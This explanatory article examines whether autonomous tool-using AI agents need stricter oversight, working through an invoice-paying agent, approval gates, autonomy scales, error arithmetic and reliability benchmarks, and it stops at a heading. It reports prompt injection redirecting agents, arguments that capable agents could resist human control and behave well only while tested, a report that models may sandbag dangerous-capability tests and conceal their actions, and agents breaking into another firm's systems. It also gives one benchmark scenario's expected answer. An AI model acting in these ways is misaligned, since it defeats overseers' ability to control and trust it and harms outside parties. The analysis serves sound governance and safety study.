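# Oversight of autonomous AI agents that use tools: whether integration and unpredictability justify stricter rules

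## What a tool-using agent is and what stricter oversight would mean

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions itself. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of text-producing program behind a chatbot. They act through tools, which are any outside software an agent can operate, such as a browser, a mailbox, a database, a payment service or a code runner. Oversight is how people limit, watch, approve, stop, correct or review what an agent does. Agents already write software and make payments, often without anyone approving each step, and researchers, companies and regulators disagree about whether agents need stricter oversight than other AI receives.

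The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of what counts as an agent. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats it as a matter of degree, based on how complex the system's goal and surroundings are, how well it adapts to surprises, and how little supervision it needs. Anyone who drafts a rule only for agents therefore has to choose a cut-off point on a scale.

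### How an agent works

An agent works in a cycle. A person types in a goal, or an event such as an incoming email triggers one. The model writes a plan, then names a tool and the inputs for it. Code wrapped around the model carries out the call. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this code and its accessories "scaffolding". The result comes back as text, which the model reads before it writes anything further. If the result does not fit the plan, the model revises it, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or someone stops it.

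In *The Future of Agentic AI*, the DRCF, a joint forum of four British regulators, distinguishes ordinary generative AI, which responds to queries, from agents, which plan workflows and execute actions. A plain chatbot stops after its answer, so if it gets a bank account number wrong, no money moves until a clerk copies the number into a payment form, and the clerk may notice the mistake.

A fixed automation script can move money on its own, but a programmer has written every step in advance, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Mohanty (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, makes a similar comparison with an ordinary API call, a request from one program to another that usually goes to a single predetermined address. A script can have the same reach as an agent, and a chatbot can be just as hard to predict, so the argument for stricter rules depends on the new combination of the two.

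### An agent that pays invoices

A manufacturer might give an agent in its accounts office the goal of paying suppliers' invoices on time. The manufacturer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. The developer is whoever trains the model or builds the agent, and a different firm may do each. The example is invented but ordinary. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a business system with separate functions for capturing invoices, validating them, spotting duplicates and making payments.

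An invoice arrives by email, and the agent plans to read it, check it and pay it. It opens the attachment and records the supplier, the amount and the bank details. It can then check the invoice using a procedure like the one in *TRACE* (2026), which includes a record of an agent validating a $45,000 consulting invoice. The procedure is to confirm that the supplier is on the approved list, match the invoice against the purchase order and the delivery receipt, find a contract in force, and confirm the budget.

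Suppose the receipt shows fewer goods than the invoice bills for. A script would reject the invoice. The agent revises its plan, searches the mailbox for an explanation, finds a credit note from the supplier, subtracts it and pays the smaller sum. Nobody programmed it to look for credit notes. The company bought an agent because it can choose such steps itself, which also means nobody could have listed beforehand everything it might do.

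An agent needs a permission for each system it uses. A permission is a technical grant that lets an agent use a given system or take a given kind of action.

| System | Permission the agent holds | What a mistake leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read messages and attachments; send replies | A sent reply, which nobody can recall |
| Supplier database | Read only | Nothing in the database itself |
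| Purchase orders and delivery receipts | Read only | Nothing in the records themselves |
| Contracts, budgets and company policies | Read only | Nothing in the files themselves |
| Invoice ledger | Read and write | A wrong entry, which a clerk can correct |
| Payment service | Register payments; approve payments | Money in the wrong account |

Together these permissions make up the agent's integration, the extent to which it is connected to other systems and can read or change them. Read-only access to the mailbox is riskier than it looks in the table, because any stranger can send mail to it. An invoice could carry a prompt injection, which is text that is placed in material an agent reads and makes the agent follow someone else's instructions.

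Having a permission also differs from having the authority to use it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a set of tests for office agents, has an accounts supervisor ask an agent to register a payment of 86,400 and to approve it if it falls within her limit. The policy file one would open first sets the limit at 100,000, but a later notice cut it to 50,000, effective four days before the request. The agent should register the payment, leave it unapproved and refer it to the finance manager. The test counts approval as harm. The record in *TRACE* identifies a similar weak point, labelling the agent's lookup of the payment procedure as the root cause. In both cases, the trouble starts with the company documents that the agent read or failed to read, not with a broken payment tool.

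### Where people can intervene

Limits on access come first. The manufacturer can withhold permission to edit suppliers' bank details, and it can set the payment service to refuse any account that is not in the supplier database. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call the second measure tool fencing. The tool itself rejects the forbidden call, so the limit holds whatever text the model produces. IMDA adds a rule of thumb that people should not be able to give an agent permissions they don't have themselves.

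An approval gate is a point where an agent must get a person's consent before acting. The manufacturer might place one before every payment above 10,000 and before the first payment to any new supplier. IMDA recommends gates for irreversible actions, meaning those whose effects nobody can undo at reasonable cost. Its examples include making payments and sending communications. Read literally, the recommendation would require a clerk to approve every email the agent sends to a supplier, so the staff time needed for gates can grow quickly.

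Safin and Balta separate a checkpoint, which always halts the work at a set step, from escalation, where the agent itself stops when it is unsure. The difference matters in the case of the 86,400 payment. An agent that had missed the change notice would have no reason to escalate, whereas a checkpoint would still bring the payment to a person. (That person would need to know the new limit, of course.)

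Monitoring lets people see what the agent is doing, and logs let them see what it has done. Software could raise an alert when the agent pays the same supplier twice in a day, and a log could record every tool call with its inputs. The log is of little use if the agent works under a clerk's login, so IMDA advises giving each agent its own identity, tied where necessary to a responsible person or department.

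The manufacturer can stop the agent within seconds by cutting off its access, but that will not undo a payment already made. Delaying payments helps. The agent places them in a queue, the bank receives them in the evening, and a clerk can cancel them until then. Safin and Balta call this write staging. Stopping an agent can also be harder than it sounds. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent may start further agents to do parts of a task, and that people lack methods for telling when it has.

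Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards can catch problems that other checks missed. For example, an auditor could compare a monthly sample of payments with the purchase orders. IMDA also wants organisations to audit the people who approve the agent's actions, since people tend to over-trust a system that has worked well so far.

### A scale of autonomy

Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person deciding or approving each step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade it by the role left to the user. Applied to the invoice agent, their five levels look like this:

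| Level | The user's role | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk runs the process and asks the agent to summarise or compare documents |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent divide the pile, and the clerk can take over the agent's share |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the clerk for preferences, such as whom to pay first |
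| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it hits an obstacle or a payment that needs sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays everything; the clerk can read the log and press an emergency stop |

An agent can operate at different levels for different tasks, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026). Our agent might read mail at level 5 and make payments at level 4.

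Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can still be required to ask before each action. They also distinguish autonomy from "agency", which in practice depends on the agent's tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all night without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. Safin and Balta turn agency into a second five-level scale, which runs from drafting with supplied text to changes that are hard to reverse, with payments at the top. In their view, each scale limits the other. An agent with more autonomy can safely be given less agency, because fewer people are catching its errors. An invoice agent that pays without approval would be at the top of both scales, where they see the highest barrier to practical deployment.

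This is one scale among several. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded automation back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for undersea teleoperation, then adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects other scales, including one by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy come with more capable AI. This is close to the link between capability and autonomy that Feng and colleagues want to remove. Scales can also use the same label differently. At level 5, Feng and colleagues let the user only switch the agent off, while Safin and Balta let a supervisor intervene. A law banning "level 5 agents" would therefore have to specify which definition applied.

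### From white papers to everyday use

The debate over how to govern such systems took shape in 2023, with the OpenAI white paper and a conference paper by Chan and others on harms from increasingly agentic systems. Shavit and colleagues wrote at the time that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. By April 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released agents that could operate a web browser by clicking and typing, though AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) still called their performance unreliable.

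In 2026 governments began to address agents by name. IMDA published its framework in January, and six cyber-security agencies from five countries issued joint guidance on 1 May (CISA, 2026). By November Meta had launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United Kingdom, and British regulators were negotiating with the company over its consumer terms and its reporting, according to Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026).

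### Three answers

**Existing rules suffice as they are.** Much law is technology-neutral, meaning it applies to an activity or a harm whatever technology someone uses. On this view, a manufacturer that pays the wrong account is equally responsible whether a clerk or an agent made the payment. Poultney (2026), in *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say*, reports that four British regulators said organisations that deploy agents remain responsible under existing frameworks. According to Legal 500, the financial regulator's test depends on the activities an agent actually performs. These statements do not amount to saying that the present rules are enough, because a rule can apply to an agent and still do too little to prevent harm.

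**Existing rules need agent-specific guidance or added duties.** IMDA holds that established principles still apply but need adapting for agents, and Mohanty expects existing regulation to handle many cases but fall short in others. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), a joint guidance document, tells organisations to manage agents within their established security frameworks, but it also strictly limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That limit would probably exclude an agent with authority to pay suppliers.

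Legislation can also add duties. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, which would make consumers choose whether a buying agent must seek confirmation for every contract, for some or for none. This would place an agent-specific rule, one that applies because a system acts autonomously or uses tools, within general consumer law.

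**Agents need their own rules, possibly including a ban on some.** Feng and colleagues cite researchers who argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Shavit and colleagues mention earlier proposals that stop short of a ban: a regulatory regime aimed at agents, and legal personhood coupled with compulsory insurance.

How strict oversight should be is a separate question from whether it should come from agent-specific law, though people often confuse the two. For example, someone could want every large payment to require approval and still think existing law already gives companies enough reason to require it.

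### The argument and what would test it

Stripped down, the argument for stricter rules has two premises and a conclusion:

- **Integration:** agents can change the systems they connect to, so their errors have direct effects and can spread from one system to the next.
- **Unpredictability:** people cannot fully foresee an agent's actions from its instructions, its tests or its earlier runs, so checks made in advance will miss some of them.
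- **Conclusion:** agents call for stricter oversight than other AI receives.

IMDA's risk assessment method, which considers how bad a failure would be and how likely it is, fits this structure fairly well. An agent's power to modify data and the difficulty of reversing its actions count towards impact. Autonomy and task complexity count towards likelihood, because both make behaviour harder to predict. Access to outside systems counts towards both impact and likelihood, because a connection that lets an agent do damage elsewhere can also let in hostile text. The premises are therefore not independent, and evidence about prompt injection is relevant to both.

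To assess the premise about integration, we need to know which permissions agents hold in working organisations, what share of their actions nobody can undo, and how often a fault in one system has spread to others. If most agents only read and draft, the premise would be true of a few agents and a poor basis for rules covering all of them. Assessing unpredictability requires experiments that run the same task many times, and comparisons between an agent's behaviour in tests and after release. Agents should also be compared with the clerks they replace, who sometimes misread change notices too. If agents proved no more erratic than those clerks, their unpredictability would be a much weaker reason for stricter rules.

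Even if both premises hold, the conclusion does not justify new law unless existing law and ordinary company controls leave a gap that stricter rules would close without too great a burden. Incidents in which nobody was answerable, or in which everyone met their existing duties and harm still occurred, would suggest such a gap. Evidence that approval gates and access limits work in practice would help show that stricter rules could close it, because requiring a safeguard does little good if the safeguard fails.

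## The theoretical case for stricter rules and the objections to it

A payment service accepts any properly formed request from an account with the right permission, even if the agent that sent it has misread the invoice. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) add in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review of the technical literature, that an agent may repeat an error or build on it before anyone notices. In one of their examples, an agent deletes active files because they match the word "old"; a chatbot that made the same mistake would only produce a bad list.

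Companies tend to grant permissions one at a time, and each can look harmless. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, take the case of an agent that can read a database and send email. Either act alone is routine, but a confidential read followed by an outside email may be a leak, and nobody could tell by inspecting one step without the other. Ordinary access control checks whether the agent may send email and takes no account of what it has just read. (All three authors have ties to a vendor, Kyvvu, and their paper is conceptual, with no experiments.)

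The programmer Simon Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": private data, text from outsiders, and a way to send information out. The invoice agent has all three. Its access to contracts is read-only, so it can't damage the files, but a prompt injection in an invoice could make it put a rival's prices in a reply. Removing any one of the three would prevent that leak, but the agent has to read outsiders' text to process invoices. Checking combinations by hand also quickly gets harder as the number of systems grows. Six systems make 15 pairs, which someone could review in an afternoon, while fifty make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

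Errors can also spread from one system to another. For example, cash-forecasting software may read a wrong ledger entry, and a second agent may then order stock based on the forecast. Syed and colleagues note that an agent's stored memory can carry corrupted information from one session to the next. Kolt (2026), a law professor whose *Governing AI Agents* has the same title as Mohanty's paper, warns that failures could spread quickly where agents rely on one another. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank where an advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then hands a task to an agent on the trading side. Neither agent breaks a rule, but together they breach the barrier between the two departments. These examples show that faults can spread in these ways, but not how often they do.

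### Normal accidents

The best-known theory of such failures comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his study of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Perrow sorted systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions are linear when parts affect each other in an expected and visible order, and complex when they affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily see. Coupling is loose when there is enough slack for people to pause or improvise, and tight when one event quickly forces the next. A university is complex but loosely coupled, and a dam is linear but tightly coupled.

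Perrow argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw, too fast for operators to stop. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

Agents fit the complexity half of Perrow's theory well. Whatever an agent reads can influence what it does next, so a credit note, a policy file and a stranger's email can interact even though no engineer linked them. How tightly the system is coupled depends on the deployer. With the same model and tools, the invoice agent is tightly coupled if its payments go out immediately and much more loosely coupled if they wait in a queue until evening. The theory is therefore a better argument for building in delays than for treating every agent as hazardous. It also implies that adding safeguards carries a risk, because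 each one is another part that can fail or interact with the others.

Agents also differ from Perrow's machinery in that they can look for another route when one is blocked, as the invoice agent did when it found the credit note. That flexibility loosens the coupling, but the new route may itself be an interaction nobody planned. Perrow was also writing about accidental failures that happen to coincide, whereas prompt injection is closer to sabotage and needs a different theory.

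His critics, the "high reliability" school, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where trained crews run complex, tightly coupled operations with few serious accidents. Their evidence weakens the claim that such accidents are inevitable, but it applies less well to a company that gives an agent payment access without assigning anyone to monitor it.

### Three kinds of unpredictability

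People mean at least three things when they call agents unpredictable, and the differences affect what testing can achieve.

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same agent may take different steps on the same task. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify "the" behaviour of an agent before release, because there is no single behaviour to verify. They are right, but if the tasks stay similar, running an agent thousands of times will still show how often it goes wrong, just as insurers can price fire insurance without predicting which house will burn down.

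**Unforeseen means to a given goal.** *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which stays with the user, from solution autonomy, which the user hands to the agent. Kolt's example, an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, leaves open which platform to use, what to sell and how to treat customers. Kolt also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a system may push to an extreme anything its goal leaves out. An agent could do this identically on every run, so repeating one test many times would not expose the problem unless testers had thought of the situation in which the omission matters.

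Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that if a machine acts too fast for us to interfere, we had better be sure we gave it the purpose we really want. Arthur Samuel, who had built a draughts program that learned from play, published a rebuttal the same year, arguing that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. Both could be right about the invoice agent, because its search for the credit note follows from its training and instructions, yet nobody at the company expected it.

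**Redirection by outside text.** As Syed and colleagues explain, current language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text they read. The chance that outside text will redirect an agent depends partly on what attackers stand to gain. They have little reason to attack an agent that can only book meeting rooms, but once the same agent can make payments, they will look for weaknesses the testers missed. Resisting the attacks in a test is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist next year's attacks.

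### The arithmetic of long tasks

Even a small error rate matters when a task has many steps. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another, its chance of completing a task that requires 50 correct steps is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
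| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

The independence assumption leaves out several things, including agents' ability to notice and repair errors. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs 80% of those errors, only 0.2% of steps end in an unrepaired error, and it completes 50 steps about 90.5% of the time.

Errors can also cluster. An agent might misread company policy in one task out of a hundred, get every step of that task wrong, and perform perfectly otherwise. Its success rate per step is still 99%, but it completes 99% of its tasks instead of the 60.5% expected if errors were independent. However, a shared cause can make many tasks fail at once. If every copy of an agent misses the same policy notice, hundreds of payments could go wrong on the same morning.

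Early mistakes can also make later ones more likely, because the agent treats its own wrong result as fact. The success rate then falls as the task goes on, so tests of single steps overstate how well the agent will do on long tasks. The table is therefore useful as a warning about task length, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent. It also measures failure, which can happen without harm, as when an agent gets stuck on step 31 and gives up.

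### How the two premises combine

A simple formula connects unpredictability with integration:

**Expected harm = number of tasks × chance of an out-of-scope act per task × cost of such an act**

An out-of-scope act is one the agent had no authority to take. Unpredictability makes such acts more likely, and integration makes them more costly. Suppose the invoice agent handles 200,000 invoices a year and acts out of scope once in every 10,000, or 20 times a year. The costs below are invented.

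| What the agent can reach | Average cost per act | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts only; a clerk sends and pays | $20 | $400 |
| Small payments to listed suppliers | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Any payment to any account | $60,000 | $1,200,000 |

The agent is equally erratic in all three rows. Restricting the payment service is much easier than making the agent more reliable. To lower the bottom row's figure to $40,000 without reducing the agent's reach, the developer would have to make it 30 times more reliable, at one out-of-scope act in 300,000 tasks. Proving that would also be expensive, because 95% confidence that such acts are rarer than one in 300,000 requires about 900,000 realistic test runs without a single one.

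Even a very low rate of out-of-scope acts adds up when many companies use the same agent. If a vendor supplied the agent to 5,000 such companies and cut the rate to one in a million tasks, each company would see an out-of-scope act about once in five years and might reasonably call the agent safe. Across all the companies' tasks, about a billion a year, there would still be about 1,000 such acts annually, and no single company would have enough cases to spot a pattern.

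The formula has three weaknesses. It treats the chance and the cost as independent, although wider access attracts attackers and so tends to raise both. It counts one loss of $5 million the same as 5,000 losses of $1,000, which makes little sense for a company that the single loss would bankrupt. It also leaves out the mistakes made by the clerks the agent replaces.

### Kolt's argument from agency

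Lawyers and economists have long studied what happens when one person, the principal, gets another, the agent, to act for them. Kolt uses their work to diagnose the problems with AI agents. He doesn't claim that software is legally an agent, and he notes that it can't be one on the usual American view.

The first problem is limited information. An employer rarely knows everything about a job candidate's abilities and may struggle to judge the work afterwards. Someone who deploys an AI agent faces both difficulties, and Kolt adds that finding out what such a system "knows" is still an open scientific question. The second problem is discretion, because no instruction covers every case. Human agents must interpret their instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. An AI agent also has to interpret its instructions, and it may delegate part of the job to other agents, which know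 even less about what the principal wanted.

Kolt is more cautious about loyalty. Self-interest is the main source of trouble with human agents, and he finds limited though growing evidence that AI agents pursue anything like it. But for-profit companies build these systems, and an agent could serve its developer at the user's expense, for instance by using confidential information to train new models.

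Kolt then considers the usual remedies. Incentives work on people because people want money and fear losing their jobs. An AI agent has neither motive by default, and giving it a stake of its own would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Its failures also often come from incompetence, which incentives won't fix.

Agents are hard to monitor because they act quickly and do a large volume of work. A person may also be unable to judge work that a company automated because agents do it better than people. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, though Kolt notes that they would have the same kinds of faults.

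Enforcement against people relies on dismissal, fines and disgrace. A company can switch an agent off, but that may be costly if the business depends on it, and fines do not deter software.

The point about fines is weaker than it first looks, because the law doesn't need to deter the software itself. Courts hold a forklift's owner liable for the harm it causes, and the owner responds by fitting better brakes. Kolt would presumably agree, since his own proposals include liability for the people and firms involved.

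His point about information still holds. Liability improves safety when the party that pays can foresee the problem and act on it. Reed and colleagues argue that knowledge about an AI system is scattered along its supply chain, so the company using it may not know about a weakness its developer introduced. That is a reason to put some duties on developers or make them share what they know, but it doesn't obviously justify treating agents differently from other AI products with the same supply chain.

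### Agents that nobody can safely test

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, makes a more radical claim. It discusses long-term planning agents, which choose among plans by how well each is likely to serve a goal over a long period. Its main concern is agents built with reinforcement learning, which trains a system to obtain as much reward as possible. If people can withhold the reward, a sufficiently capable agent has a reason to stop them from interfering.

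Testers would then have no safe way to get a result they can trust. A test that gives the agent a real opportunity to escape human control is itself dangerous. Without that opportunity, a capable agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave well until a real one comes. The authors conclude that governments should not allow developers to build such agents.

An invoice agent is very different from this. Its goal ends with the invoice, and its model learned mostly by imitating human text. The argument also depends on the agent being able to tell tests from real work and act differently in each, an ability that was largely theoretical in 2024 but is less so now. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a 40-member body established by the UN General Assembly, reported in July that models may understand when they are being tested and could temporarily lower their scores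 on tests of dangerous capabilities. The panel also cites research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

That makes the dilemma more relevant to the most advanced agents, but it doesn't show that ordinary agents have the long-range goals the argument requires. The argument is a serious case for strict rules on a narrow class of systems, but extending it to every system that uses tools would be a mistake.

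### The UN panel on loss of control

The panel's July report says there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions. The panel returned to the subject in September, after agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the release announcing the panel's brief on the breach, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

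Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, lists three conditions that could lead to that outcome: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The environment corresponds closely to integration, and a misaligned goal is one way an agent can become unpredictable. Capability is not part of either premise, and it complicates the usual hope that better agents will be safer.

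Greater competence can reduce random mistakes, but it can make matters worse when a system consistently works towards a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief on this point. As the table of long tasks illustrates, an agent that improves from 99% to 99.9% reliability per step becomes much more likely to complete a 50-step job, whether or not anyone wanted that job done.

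The panel says the default interpretation of the breach is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. If so, the remedy is to enforce ordinary security standards, since removing the permissive environment would have been enough to prevent it. The panel's more serious worry is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do, so that today's safeguards may stop working once agents can plan around them. This worry is about where the technology is heading, and the panel explicitly does not predict severe loss of control.

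The definition also doesn't say how often an attempt to stop an agent must fail before control is no longer "reliable". The panel's agreement with the *Science* article is not fully independent support either, because Bengio, Kolt and Russell all co-wrote the article.

### "Employees and ordinary software are no different"

One objection is that agents need no stricter rules if the law already copes with the risks from fallible people and ordinary software. Companies give clerks access to bank accounts even though clerks misread notices, steal, and fall for fraudulent emails, which work roughly the way prompt injection works on an agent. Ordinary software can also do great damage, as in 2012, when a faulty trading program at the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

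Reed and colleagues reply that agents are less predictable than employees because they don't reach decisions as people do. An agent may confuse correlation with causation or accept risks that its user would refuse, and its explanation of a decision may be unrelated to the real cause. (Microsoft helped fund the research, and the authors take responsibility for the views in it.) These reasons are plausible, but they aren't measurements of unpredictability. People also give misleading explanations of their decisions, and it would take controlled comparisons to establish whether agents or people are more erratic on a given task.

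A better reply is that many agents are copies of one another. Among a thousand clerks with different habits, one will probably question a strange instruction, but a thousand copies of one agent may all accept it. Ordinary software shares this weakness, as the Knight Capital failure showed, but engineers can usually reproduce a bug and trace it to a line of code. The real case for treating agents differently is that they combine software's speed and duplication with an employee's freedom to choose how to do the job. This case is strongest for agents that many companies use at once.

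### "The risk lies in the use"

Another objection is that rules should depend on what a system does, regardless of the technology inside it. An agent that books meeting rooms poses less danger than a simple script that releases payments. Syed and colleagues lend this objection some support by sorting agents into four tiers according to the consequences of failure. They put scheduling in the moderate tier, managing financial accounts in the high tier and healthcare in the critical tier.

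The formula for expected harm partly supports basing rules on use, since the use largely determines how much harm an out-of-scope act would do. But the technology affects the chance of such an act, and a general-purpose agent doesn't have one fixed use. If someone gives a room-booking agent access to the company's payment account, its risk changes even though the model stays the same. Syed and colleagues warn of this problem, in which safeguards suited to low-risk uses carry over into high-risk ones.

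A rule could address the problem by applying to any system that can make irreversible payments unattended. It would also cover the dangerous script, which seems right. The objection therefore succeeds against a rule that treats all agents alike, but it still allows strict rules based on permissions.

### "Nobody can say what an agent is"

In 1897, Kolt notes, a British judge complained that no word was more constantly abused than "agent". Computer scientists have not made it much clearer. Kolt quotes a leading AI textbook that defines an agent as just something that acts, which would cover a thermostat, although the book adds that people expect more of computer agents. A legal definition could also invite evasion. If a rule covered only systems that act without approval, a company could have a clerk click an approval button 500 times a day and claim that its product was no longer an agent.

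Rules can set limits on things that vary by degree. Legislators could do this for drunkenness because blood alcohol can be measured. An AI agent's permissions are fairly easy to measure, since someone had to grant each of them. Its autonomy is harder to measure, because it depends on whether the clerk approving its actions reads anything before clicking. This is another reason to base rules on what a system can do rather than on what its maker calls it.

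### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a broader challenge in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity was, over decades and with people remaining in control. New methods arrive quickly, but organisations are slow to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power. A very capable system can do little harm if nobody gives it access to act, and engineers already know how to withhold access, build in fail-safes and stop a process that misbehaves.

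They oppose drastic policy based on speculative risks, such as restricting who may develop advanced AI, but they do not oppose oversight itself. They would probably approve of most of the limits a sensible company would put on an invoice agent. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to absorb failures of many kinds. They also doubt that a seriously misaligned system would be given a critical role, because it would first have to prove reliable in roles where less is at stake.

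The clearest disagreement with Cohen and colleagues is over working up from small tasks to large ones. This is a good method if behaviour at low stakes predicts behaviour at high stakes. It generally does for random mistakes, but it is less reliable for prompt injection, since attackers may wait until the agent has access to something valuable. Cohen and colleagues deny that low-stakes behaviour is predictive at all for a capable long-term planner, which would have every reason to behave well while people were watching.

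The pace of adoption is also in dispute. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says AI has cut adoption times from decades to months, and points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that trying a chatbot is very different from letting an agent run a payments department. Their account is less convincing about harm to outsiders. A company has good reason to protect its own bank account, but much less reason to protect another firm that its agent might damage, and Hugging Face was one such outsider. Rules that make companies pay for such damage, which governments have long applied to factories, are compatible with seeing AI as a normal technology.

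### What stricter rules would cost

Stricter rules can also prevent useful work. The panel's July report says agents in automated chemistry laboratories have made materials discovery more than ten times faster, and that AI-assisted screening of scientific papers may have cut workloads by about 60% in some research settings. These are favourable examples and weak evidence about the average office. Kolt accepts that both the gains and the risks grow with the scope people give to agents, so a rule that narrows that scope will usually reduce both.

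The invoice agent shows that the value of a stricter rule depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Suppose a rule requires a clerk to approve each of its 200,000 payments a year. At two minutes per payment and $40 an hour, this costs about $267,000 a year. If the agent can pay any account, with an expected harm of $1.2 million, the rule is worthwhile as long as clerks prevent at least 22% of the losses. If the agent is limited to small payments to listed suppliers, the rule costs more than six times the harm it could prevent.

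## Controlled tests of how predictable agents are

Testers can measure how predictable an agent is by giving it the same tasks many times. Before each run, they reset the database, the mailbox and anything else the agent may have changed, so that every run starts the same way. They then look at how often the agent succeeds and whether it fails on the same tasks each time.

### Succeeding in all k attempts

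The usual measure, written pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks in the test. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, it has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row.

Agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in predictability. Suppose one agent has an independent 90% chance of success on every attempt at each of ten tasks, while another always completes nine of them and always fails the tenth. Both succeed in 90% of runs, but pass^8, the average chance of completing a task eight times out of eight, is 43% for the first agent and 90% for the second. A company could give the task the second agent fails to a clerk, but it wouldn't know which of the first agent's tasks to hand over.

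Testers estimate pass^k as the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeds. If an agent succeeds in seven of eight runs, 21 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 75%. Pass@k is instead the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and here pass@2 would be 100%. Pass@k is useful for writing code, where a programmer can run several versions and keep one that works, but much less useful for payments, because the failed attempts may already have sent money.

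*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer-service agents and introduced pass^k, which measures how often an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task. A language model played the customer, and the test compared the shop's or airline's final database with the correct result. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded in about 61% of runs, and it succeeded in all eight runs on about 25% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, the second figure would have been about 2%. Most of GPT-4o's failures must therefore have been concentrated in particular tasks, but it was still far from dependable.

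More recent models do better, but the gap remains. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times each. The team included Microsoft staff and interns. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, gave agents 45 audit forms to complete from the records of invented companies, with eight runs per form. (Several of the authors worked at Modus Audit, which has a commercial interest in the subject.)

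| Test | Model | Success per run | Success in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| Huang and colleagues, 8 runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.2% | 44.4% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate in the first test, but they would be very different to supervise. Astra completed nearly half the tasks every time and succeeded in only about 21% of runs on the rest. Kimi-K3 completed fewer than a fifth of the tasks every time and succeeded in about 48% of runs on the rest. A company would learn very little from one successful trial of a task that Kimi-K3 completes only some of the time.

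Astra was much less consistent on the audit forms, so a company can't assume that an agent will be as consistent in the company's own accounts office as in someone else's test. The audit scores also depend on strict marking, because each form had about ten checks and missing one that applied failed the form. But a form could still pass with mistakes that the checks didn't cover.

### Consistent failure

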